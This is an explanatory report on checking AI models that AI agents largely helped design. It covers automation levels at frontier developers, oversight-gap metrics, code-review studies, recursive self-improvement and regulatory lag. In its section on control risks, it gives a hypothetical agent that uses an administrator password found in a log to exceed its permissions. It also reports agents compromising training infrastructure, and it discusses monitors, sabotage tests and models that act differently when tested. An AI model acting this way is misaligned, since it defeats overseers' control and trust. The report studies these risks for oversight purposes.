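# Checking AI-Designed Models When Development Outpaces Regulation and Verification

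## What AI-designed models are and how they are checked today

An AI-designed model is an AI model for which other AI systems did a substantial part of the design, coding, experiments or evaluation. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude have gradually come to fit this definition. Until about 2023, staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, wrote nearly all of the code and ran the experiments themselves. AI agents, programs that pursue a task on a computer over many steps with limited supervision, now do much of that work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each now say AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

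### How developers make a large model

A developer first gathers text, code and images on a very large scale, then filters out duplicates, junk, hazardous material and the questions from any test it plans to use later. AI models generate some of the data. Engineers then write the training code, which spreads the computation over thousands of chips and determines how the model learns. In the main training run (pre-training), the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the code adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the errors. Staff watch the run for signs of failure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe this as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

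At that point the model can do little more than continue a text. Later training (post-training) shapes its behaviour. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then lets it attempt tasks in simulated settings (environments) and rewards the attempts that score well, a method called reinforcement learning. The developer then evaluates the model and starts using it internally, often well before releasing it to the public. Because internal use includes research, an unreleased model can help build its successor. Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules that take effect only at public release therefore miss part of the risk.

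In practice, the order is less tidy. The research institute Epoch AI considered sorting research tasks by training stage but decided against it, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code recur at every stage. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead groups more than sixty tasks into six kinds of activity: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

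AI systems now take part in all six, but very unevenly. In November 2026 OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report put the success rate of agents working alone at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds figures from OpenAI's data of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. It also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the rates do not measure the models alone. According to the same article, OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pre-training researcher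 said an agent had suggested important ones.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes an experiment with a similar division of labour. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

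### Degrees of AI design

"AI-designed" is a matter of degree, which varies from step to step within one model. Epoch AI rates each research task from 0 to 5, though its researchers say the ratings are quite subjective. The right-hand column below applies these levels to a hypothetical job, making a filter for training data.

| Level | What the AI system does | A data filter at this level |
|---|---|---|
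| 0, not used | Nothing | An engineer writes and tests the filter alone |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with look-ups, ideas or wording | The engineer asks a chatbot which text-matching function to use |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | AI drafts some functions; the engineer reads every line |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | The engineer sets the rules; AI writes the filter and its tests |
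| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks for cleaner data; AI picks the rules and runs the filter; the engineer approves the result |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices that the data need cleaning, builds the filter and puts it to use |

For a checker, the important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, because an engineer who set the rules can explain them, while one who approved a result may not be able to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues note that Epoch AI's definition of "leads" does not require the supervisor to understand the work.

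In September 2026, Anthropic rated its own AI research and development on this scale. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It also reported that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher and none was at level 5. About two-thirds was therefore at level 3. The company based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

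Anthropic's other well-known figure, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, does not correspond to a fixed point on the scale, because a line counts the same whether an engineer dictated the function or handed over the whole project. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated a higher share, 90% or more, because they included scripts and experimental code.

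OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports a milestone rather than a percentage. The company says it reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six activities but published no automation level. Human direction suggests level 3, while completing a task of several days from one request would be level 4. Level 3 fits the intervention data better, since people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the preceding six months. However, OpenAI estimated in November that, between March and October, agents' success rate without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of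 four to eight hours.

Nobody can rank the two companies on these numbers, because one counts lines, another counts rated work and a third counts tasks by length, and the companies took the measurements themselves. The fullest outside assessment so far comes from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that people remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, while Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown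 Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster.

### Errors and control risks

People who check such a model look for two things. The first is error. Suppose an agent writes a filter to keep test questions out of the training data, but the filter catches only exact wording. Questions with altered punctuation get through, the model learns the answers, and its test scores come out too high. Nobody has misbehaved, but staff get no warning that the scores are wrong and may rely on them when building the next model. Bodkin and colleagues stress that such flaws may be impossible to detect, and that they are expensive to fix once they are in a trained model because it has to be trained again.

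The other is control risk, in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and nobody notices or stops it in time. For example, a developer might tell an agent to repair a stalled training job. The agent lacks permission to restart the job, but it finds an administrator's password in a log file and uses it to do so. The job then runs perfectly, and no test of the finished model would reveal what the agent did. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure after finding that agents had compromised it.

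Errors and breaches of control require different evidence. To find the faulty filter, someone has to feed it documents with known contents and count what gets through, while finding the misused password means comparing the agent's actions with its permissions. Anthropic mostly automates this comparison. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August, that an automatic monitor checked every action before execution, and that the monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for review, of which about 50 reached a person. The categories can overlap, since an agent that deliberately spoiled a data filter would cause both an error and a breach of control.

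### Who does the checking

Verification means using evidence to establish that a system, or a claim about it, meets a stated requirement. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In an audit, someone independent of the work examines a developer's systems, records and practices against stated criteria. A standard is a written, agreed specification of what to check, how to check it, and what result is acceptable. It binds a company only if a law or contract requires the company to follow it. Regulations are rules that a public authority can enforce.

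For the data filter, for example, a standard might allow no more than one test question in ten thousand to survive filtering. An engineer would then verify the filter by planting altered test questions and counting how many survive. An evaluation of the finished model on fresh questions would expose inflated scores. An auditor would ask for the records of the engineer's count and repeat it, and a regulation could require the developer to give the auditor access.

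Developers do most of the checking today. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Outside evaluators work largely by invitation, but they can still disagree with the company that invites them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to an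 employee's, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

Government institutes test models and fund research into testing. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute funded Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which collected researchers' suggestions for evaluating the relevant capabilities. Standards bodies have produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are certified under it. Its auditors confirm that management processes exist, so a certificate is not evidence that a particular filter works. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary AEF-1 sets conditions for the independence and access of outside evaluators, but, as Bodkin and colleagues note, it does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

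Regulators have the smallest role. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Neither law provides a way to proactively verify that a developer follows its own plan, as the policy writer Dean Ball argued in February 2026 in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He compares this to requiring companies to publish accounts in a world without auditors. Ball nonetheless opposes mandatory technical standards for now, because he doubts officials could design good ones and thinks bad ones would probably reduce safety.

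### The argument that checking will fall behind

The worry about AI-designed models has a simple structure:

1. AI speeds up the design and testing of models, so developers produce more code, experiments and decisions each month.
2. Checking and rule-making depend on human time, or else on trust in AI checkers.
3. Therefore the share of the work that anyone has properly checked falls, unless checking speeds up too.

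If output grows by a factor *g* and the amount of properly checked work grows by a factor *c*, the checked share is multiplied by *c/g*. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If reviewers once read all the code and still read at the same pace, they now read an eighth of it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, but reviewers' workload still depends on quantity.

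The claim about speed would be wrong if the amount of work that needs checking were not growing, for example because most AI-written code went into throwaway scripts that never affect a model. Shortages of computing power could also limit experiments. So far, evidence from OpenAI suggests that the work is growing. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

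It is less settled whether human time limits checking. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* supports the premise. It reports Anthropic's finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and that the share of interactive AI sessions given to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. However, Chan and colleagues observe that agents leave extensive logs and that a company can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable with human staff. Researchers who no longer write code could also spend that time on oversight. The premise would be wrong if an outside party planted serious faults in AI-written work and AI checkers found as many as careful human reviewers did, even where author and checker were copies of one model. Anthropic's result of one third is well below that standard,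 and it concerns bugs in a consumer service, not faults in training data. A legislature or standards body that revised its requirements as often as developers replaced their models would be a counterexample to the claim about rule-making.

Someone could also accept that a smaller share of the work will be checked and not be alarmed. Chan and colleagues focus on the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. If AI systems make fewer mistakes than people, each piece of work needs less checking, so the gap may not widen even when a smaller share is checked. The gap grows if AI errors are harder to spot, or if faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. A developer could settle much of this by having independent experts review a random sample of the unchecked work and publishing the number of serious defects for each model generation.

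## Measuring whether checking keeps up with development

Chan and colleagues separate three quantities to make the oversight gap measurable. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is how much the developer could provide with its staff, expertise and monitoring tools. Achieved oversight is how much it actually provides. The gap is demand minus achieved oversight. They count an activity as oversight only if people understand how the research works and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing an agent's output for errors.

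Suppose agents used to write two data filters a month and now write ten, so the demand for review has gone up. The developer has the capacity to meet it, because it employs enough engineers who understand filtering to review all ten. But a release is due, and the engineers approve seven of the filters without reading them. Hiring more engineers would not help this developer much, because it is not making full use of the ones it has.

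### How automation widens or narrows the gap

Automation affects all three quantities, often in both directions. More output and higher stakes raise the demand for checking, while more reliable AI systems lower it. Developers can add capacity by building AI tools that help people inspect models and logs. They can also lose capacity, because researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes, and a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to check the work. Some AI-generated results may rest on mathematics that the staff do not know.

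Bodkin and colleagues cite some experimental evidence for the loss of knowledge. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and on average did not make them significantly faster. The result may not apply to experts who delegate familiar work, since these developers were learning something new.

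How much oversight is achieved depends on how people use the time that AI saves them. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may spend it making models more capable instead of checking them, which would increase the need for oversight.

### What to measure, and who should report it

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. The table groups them by their main use to a checker, although several serve more than one purpose.

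| What it helps measure | Metric | Who should collect or report it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | AI scores on research tasks | Companies, which often publish them already | Real research is messier than a test, and test questions can leak into training data |
| Extent of automation | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Companies, once cheaper measures are in place | Results depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks |
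| Extent of automation | Division of computing power among activities | Companies; governments in confidence; outsiders can estimate it | Market demand and efficiency gains also shift it |
| Extent of automation | Computing as a share of research spending | Companies; governments in confidence | Chip prices and wasteful runs also raise it |
| Pace of progress | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed score | Companies, partly from existing data | It does not separate AI's contribution from other causes |
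| Pace of progress | Staff surveys on AI use and speed-up | Companies; outsiders can design the questions | People misjudge their own speed-up |
| Demand | Tests for sabotage, deception and similar behaviour | Companies and outside evaluators, which already run them | Models may recognise a test and behave differently |
| Demand | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, early; governments in confidence | Staff may understate AI's part |
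| Demand | Incidents in which AI subverts research | Companies; governments in confidence | Nobody counts the incidents that nobody detects |
| Demand | List of actions AI may take, with the approval each needs | Companies, early | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking |
| Capacity | Share of staged sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Companies | A test environment may differ from the real one |
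| Capacity | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies; outsiders can estimate headcount | Funding and changes of strategy also move it |
| Achieved oversight | Researchers' time by activity | Companies, early; outsiders can build the software | Time spent is a poor guide to attention |
| Achieved oversight | Defects in AI output, by depth of review | Companies, with the most effort | Existing checks may be worse at finding AI errors than human ones |

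Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with the three oversight measures that are easiest to collect: the permission list, the survey of high-stakes decisions and the record of researchers' time. These don't measure whether the oversight works. Of the fourteen measures, only the defect count directly tracks the gap between checking and development, and it requires the company to label which outputs AI produced and how carefully someone reviewed them. A company that wants this figure next year would need to start labelling now. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report to governments confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry, because figures on computing power reveal a company's strategy.

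A single metric is often ambiguous. If researchers spend more hours reviewing AI output, they may be checking more of it, or the output may have become harder to check. If AI plays a growing part in important decisions while defects also increase, that is much more worrying than either change alone. The metrics also lag behind events, and companies collect most of them. A company that feared government intervention could understate how much it has automated, which is a reason to have outsiders run the surveys.

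Bodkin and colleagues object that a company can't use any of these numbers to decide when to stop. They suggest testing whether staff understand the work instead, an idea that belongs with the question of how to divide checking between people and AI. They also propose measures for developers that no longer review code line by line. Most of these come from records of staff working with agents: how precise people's instructions are, how often they question what an agent did, how long they spend inspecting its output, and whether they correct its documentation. No frontier developer publishes such figures.

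A checker with access to a developer's records could combine these ideas as follows:

1. Choose a unit of work, such as a code change or an experiment, and write down what counts as a proper check. For code, this might be a written comment from someone other than the author.
2. Pick a baseline period before agents wrote most of the code. For each month since then, count the units and the share that received a proper check, a quick approval or nothing.
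3. Count changes to training data, reward rules and monitoring separately from throwaway scripts.
4. Have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample from each group and record the serious defects.
5. Estimate how many serious defects get past the checks each month. If that number rises, the gap is probably growing. If it holds steady while the checked share falls, the work may simply need less checking than before.

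### How fast a shortfall can build up

Illustration 1 is a single jump in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2.09-fold rise in code changes per developer at one software company. Suppose an AI company used to review all its output. If its output rises by the same factor and its review capacity rises by 20% (an invented figure), it can review 1.2 / 2.09, or 57%, of its output at the old depth.

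The effect of reviewing a smaller share of changes depends on how many contain faults. Suppose one change in ten is faulty and a proper review catches 60% of faults. If developers make 100 changes and review them all, four faulty ones get through. If they make 209 and review 57%, about fourteen do. To get back to four, the fault rate would have to fall from 10% to about 3%. When a developer says its AI systems make fewer mistakes, one can ask whether the fault rate has fallen that far.

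In illustration 2, output doubles every four months and review capacity doubles every twelve. After *t* months, the share of output that can be reviewed as thoroughly as before is 2^(*t*/12) / 2^(*t*/4) = 2^(−*t*/6), so it halves every six months.

| Months | Output | Review capacity | Share reviewable at the old depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.26 | 63% |
| 8 | 4 | 1.59 | 40% |
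| 12 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 24 | 64 | 4 | 6% |

Both doubling times are assumptions, and the one for output is shorter than the available measurements support. Merged code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, which means it doubled every seven or eight months. If output doubled every eight months and checking capacity still doubled every twelve, the share of output that could be checked after a year would be 71%.

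### A software company that doubled its output

The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after the developer first used AI, compared with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

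Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not have caused all of it. The study's main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46-fold, and two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at only about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. These lower figures are better for studying productivity, but the raw figure is more useful for oversight because reviewers have to deal with the extra pull requests whatever caused them.

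The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting code, while the number of human reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

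This is the best evidence so far that checking is limited by human time. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If each reviewer can only do a fixed amount of careful reading, then with 1.5 times the reviewers and 3.1 times the work, the share they cover should fall to 48% of its former level. It actually fell from 39% to 21%, or 54% of its former level. The median length of a change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the shortfall per line was probably worse.

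Yet the company's quality measures hardly moved. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that much of the old review was unnecessary, in which case the gap did not widen. The other is that these measures miss the faults that matter. A merge rate means little once the company has made approval easier, and staff only undo a change if they notice something wrong with it. If training data were contaminated, for instance, nobody would undo the change responsible until someone became suspicious of the test scores. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they cannot rule out a slower rise in defects, incidents or maintenance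 work.

The company is also unusual because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest. The researchers therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. The company also does not train frontier models.

### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied code closer to the kind that produces models. They collected public pull requests from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They sorted the merged changes into those with traceable AI involvement, those without it, and those from "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code by the second quarter of 2026.

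| Type of change | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | June 2026, weighted by contributors | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026, against the early-2024 non-AI rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI | 77–78% | 79% | 78% | 46% |
| Detected AI | None detected | 71% | 78% | 36% |
| Fleet operators | 44–55% | 20% | 44% | 20% |

Over the nine months, the review rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points below the rate for other changes. That figure counts every pull request equally, so a few very active projects can dominate it. When Bodkin and colleagues instead averaged review rates across projects, weighting each project by its number of core contributors, the difference disappeared.

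In a hypothetical example, project A reviews 60% of its changes and project B reviews 90%, whether or not AI wrote the code. A merges 80 AI changes and 20 others, while B merges 20 AI changes and 80 others. Across both projects, the review rate is 66% for AI changes and 84% for others, purely because the project that reviews less also uses more AI. The study therefore does not establish that reviewers neglect AI-written code. A project that adopts AI and relaxes its reviews at the same time is still a concern, but the remedy would be different.

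The fall in comments per line is more reliable, since it also appears among projects active in every quarter. It applies to code with and without detected AI use, though the code without it certainly includes some undetected AI work. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, for example, leaves no trackable label by default, so the 17% of pull requests with traceable AI use is a minimum. But comments per line fall whenever changes get longer and reviewers write the same number of comments on each. The paper's monthly totals imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 lines without detected AI use, or 770 with it, in June 2026. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1 for both types, so most of the decline in comments per line comes from longer changes. Reviewers still commented less on each change despite having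 more to read, but the line counts include generated files, which they may reasonably skip.

Other studies of coding agents have mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although those from all five merged faster. A study by He and colleagues also found that people left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on human-written changes of the same size. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review. Comment counts are a rough measure of scrutiny, because a reviewer may write a lot about a confusing change and little about a good one that they read closely.

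Automated reviewers might make up the shortfall in checking, but they do not always speed up development. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bot-written changes reviewed by GitHub's Copilot were about 21% less likely to merge at any given moment than changes without a Copilot review. Weaker code in the reviewed changes could explain this as easily as a fault in the reviewer. Measuring how many errors AI reviewers catch requires a separate test, with known faults planted in the code.

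None of this evidence comes from inside a frontier developer. Open-source projects rely partly on volunteers, work in public and have different reasons to label or conceal AI use. The evidence from companies is mostly testimony. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code any more, but this is one person's account. A company could publish its review rates without revealing research secrets.

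### Whether AI is accelerating its own development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This could mean that developers produce more code and experiments, that models improve faster, or that each improvement speeds up the next one enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Checking could fall behind simply because there is more work to check. The software company, which was not building frontier models, ran short of careful review when its volume rose to a little over three times its former level.

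Some outside evidence supports the claim that models are improving faster. METR's 1.9-fold figure for Anthropic is the most direct measurement, but comparing two periods does not by itself separate AI's contribution from that of more staff or computing power. The figure is also hard to compare with Anthropic's own threshold, which Chan and colleagues quote as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", because the baselines are different.

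Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it as acceleration that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their model begins with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is higher when a developer needs less computing to train an AI model to a given level. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Greater efficiency usually makes the next improvement harder to find, because the easy ideas are found first. But it also produces more capable AI models, *C*, which can help with the research.

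They express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Let *a* be the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *b* the effect of efficiency on capability, and *c* the effect of capability on the rate of new improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

With invented values of *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the total is 0.8. Each gain then speeds up research too little to sustain the growth rate, so growth slows unless the developer adds people or chips. If better agents raise *c* to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up. In traditional industries *a* alone is well below 1, so the outcome depends on how much AI contributes to research.

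Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would multiply by about 2.4 at 9% and by about 4 at 15%. On these figures the threshold has not been crossed, but they say the return has been increasing and do not rule out crossing it soon.

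The estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. If engineers overstate how much AI helps them, the true return is below 9%. The gap between the 2.09-fold and 1.46-fold figures at the software company suggests that a raw increase can easily exaggerate AI's contribution. Research could also stall for lack of data, chips for experiments, or people with good judgement. AI systems might improve at a narrow set of measurable optimisation problems but not at the rest of research. On the other hand, the recent rise in the unaided success rates of OpenAI's agents may reflect a rising return.

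Cunningham and colleagues list the data that companies could share to narrow this down: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the company, how the company divides research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Several overlap with Chan and colleagues' metrics, so one reporting system could serve both purposes. The answer would also affect how a developer plans its checking. Illustration 2 assumes that output doubles at a constant rate, so the developer can work out how many reviewers and tools it will need next year. If acceleration became self-sustaining and output followed, the doubling time would keep shrinking, and a plan based on last year's growth would provide too little review from the start.

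## Comparing the pace of law with the pace of model releases

A developer that falls behind on reviews can hire people or buy tools within months. A law usually takes years to pass and often longer to apply. To find out how far a rule lags behind the models it covers, a checker can use public dates:

1. Record when a government proposed the rule, when it adopted it, when the rule entered into force, and when an authority could first penalise a breach.
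2. Choose a public measure of capability and list the models that set a new record on release.
3. Count the records between those dates. If a company releases several record-setting models on one day, count the day once.
4. List what the rule assumes about the technology, such as how much computing a dangerous model needs, and check which assumptions still hold when enforcement begins.

The fourth step is needed because a count only measures how often the best model changed. A duty to publish a safety plan could work as well after twenty records as after one, while a threshold based on computing power might be out of date after five.

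### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applicants, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added them during negotiations in 2022 and 2023. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

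According to Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, models set new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index on thirteen dates between the Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, from September 2024 (OpenAI's o1-mini) to June 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5). The total is eighteen if it includes models that beat the old record but were released on the same day as a better one. Five of the thirteen dates came before the duties applied, and the other eight came in the following year, when developers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce.

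Over the same period, the top score rose from 130 to about 162. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a five-point rise roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete in METR's tests. If that relation still held, a 32-point rise would correspond to more than six doublings.

The count is approximate. GPT-5 Pro's October 2025 record was only 0.29 points above GPT-5's score, well within the margin of error. Epoch AI also recalculates every score when new test results arrive. In an earlier edition, Claude Fable 5 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so the June 2026 record disappears in that edition. Anyone who repeats the count should save the table they used. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* uses the same index and reports that the median leader since February 2024 has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

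The rules for high-risk systems are further behind. They were due to apply in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Days before the first deadline, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One of the rules postponed to December 2027 requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission is still consulting on the form for this assessment. If records continued at the rate of the Act's first two years, about one every eight weeks, there would be about 22 between entry into force and the first new deadline, and 26 by the second.

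### Measures in the United States

The table applies the same method to US measures. It counts from adoption to 1 September 2026, the date of Epoch AI's table. Starting at adoption adds one record to the EU figures.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | In force | First enforceable against developers or users | Records from adoption to enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 6 |
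| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2022–2023, by amendment | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 14 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 14 so far |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 4 so far |
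| Executive Order 14409 | Not applicable | June 2026 | June 2026 | Never; participation is voluntary | Not applicable |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not adopted | – | – | – |

Illinois has also passed a frontier law. According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, its annual independent audits begin in 2028.

California's law went from proposal to enforcement in less than a year, so a long delay is not inevitable. But the law is much narrower than the AI Act, which covers products as different as toys and police cameras.

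Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets even shorter deadlines, but for federal agencies. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. Within 30 days, agencies had to prioritise the cyber defence of military, national-security and civilian government systems. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The White House budget office had to look for grant money for AI tools that detect such flaws. The deadline for expanding the hiring of cybersecurity specialists was 60 days.

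Agencies also had 60 days to design two arrangements for AI developers. One is a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It also tells the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers.

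For a checker, the order's main limitation is its scope. It doesn't cover a model that is unremarkable at hacking, even if AI systems designed most of the model and contaminated its training data. The 30 days of access also come before outside partners receive the model, but the developer may already have used it for months in its own research by then.

Congress has passed no law on frontier models since the elections of November 2026, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that the next Congress may attempt new guardrails. There has been some movement on two other AI measures, but neither would require anyone to check a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the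 Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with data centres' energy costs. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a push to add stricter controls on chip exports to the year-end defence bill.

### Why rules take so long

Some of the delay is deliberate. The AI Act took about 38 months from proposal to adoption, then another 26 before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Legislators added the second period to give companies time to prepare and the Commission time to set up an enforcement body. They could have made it shorter, as California did.

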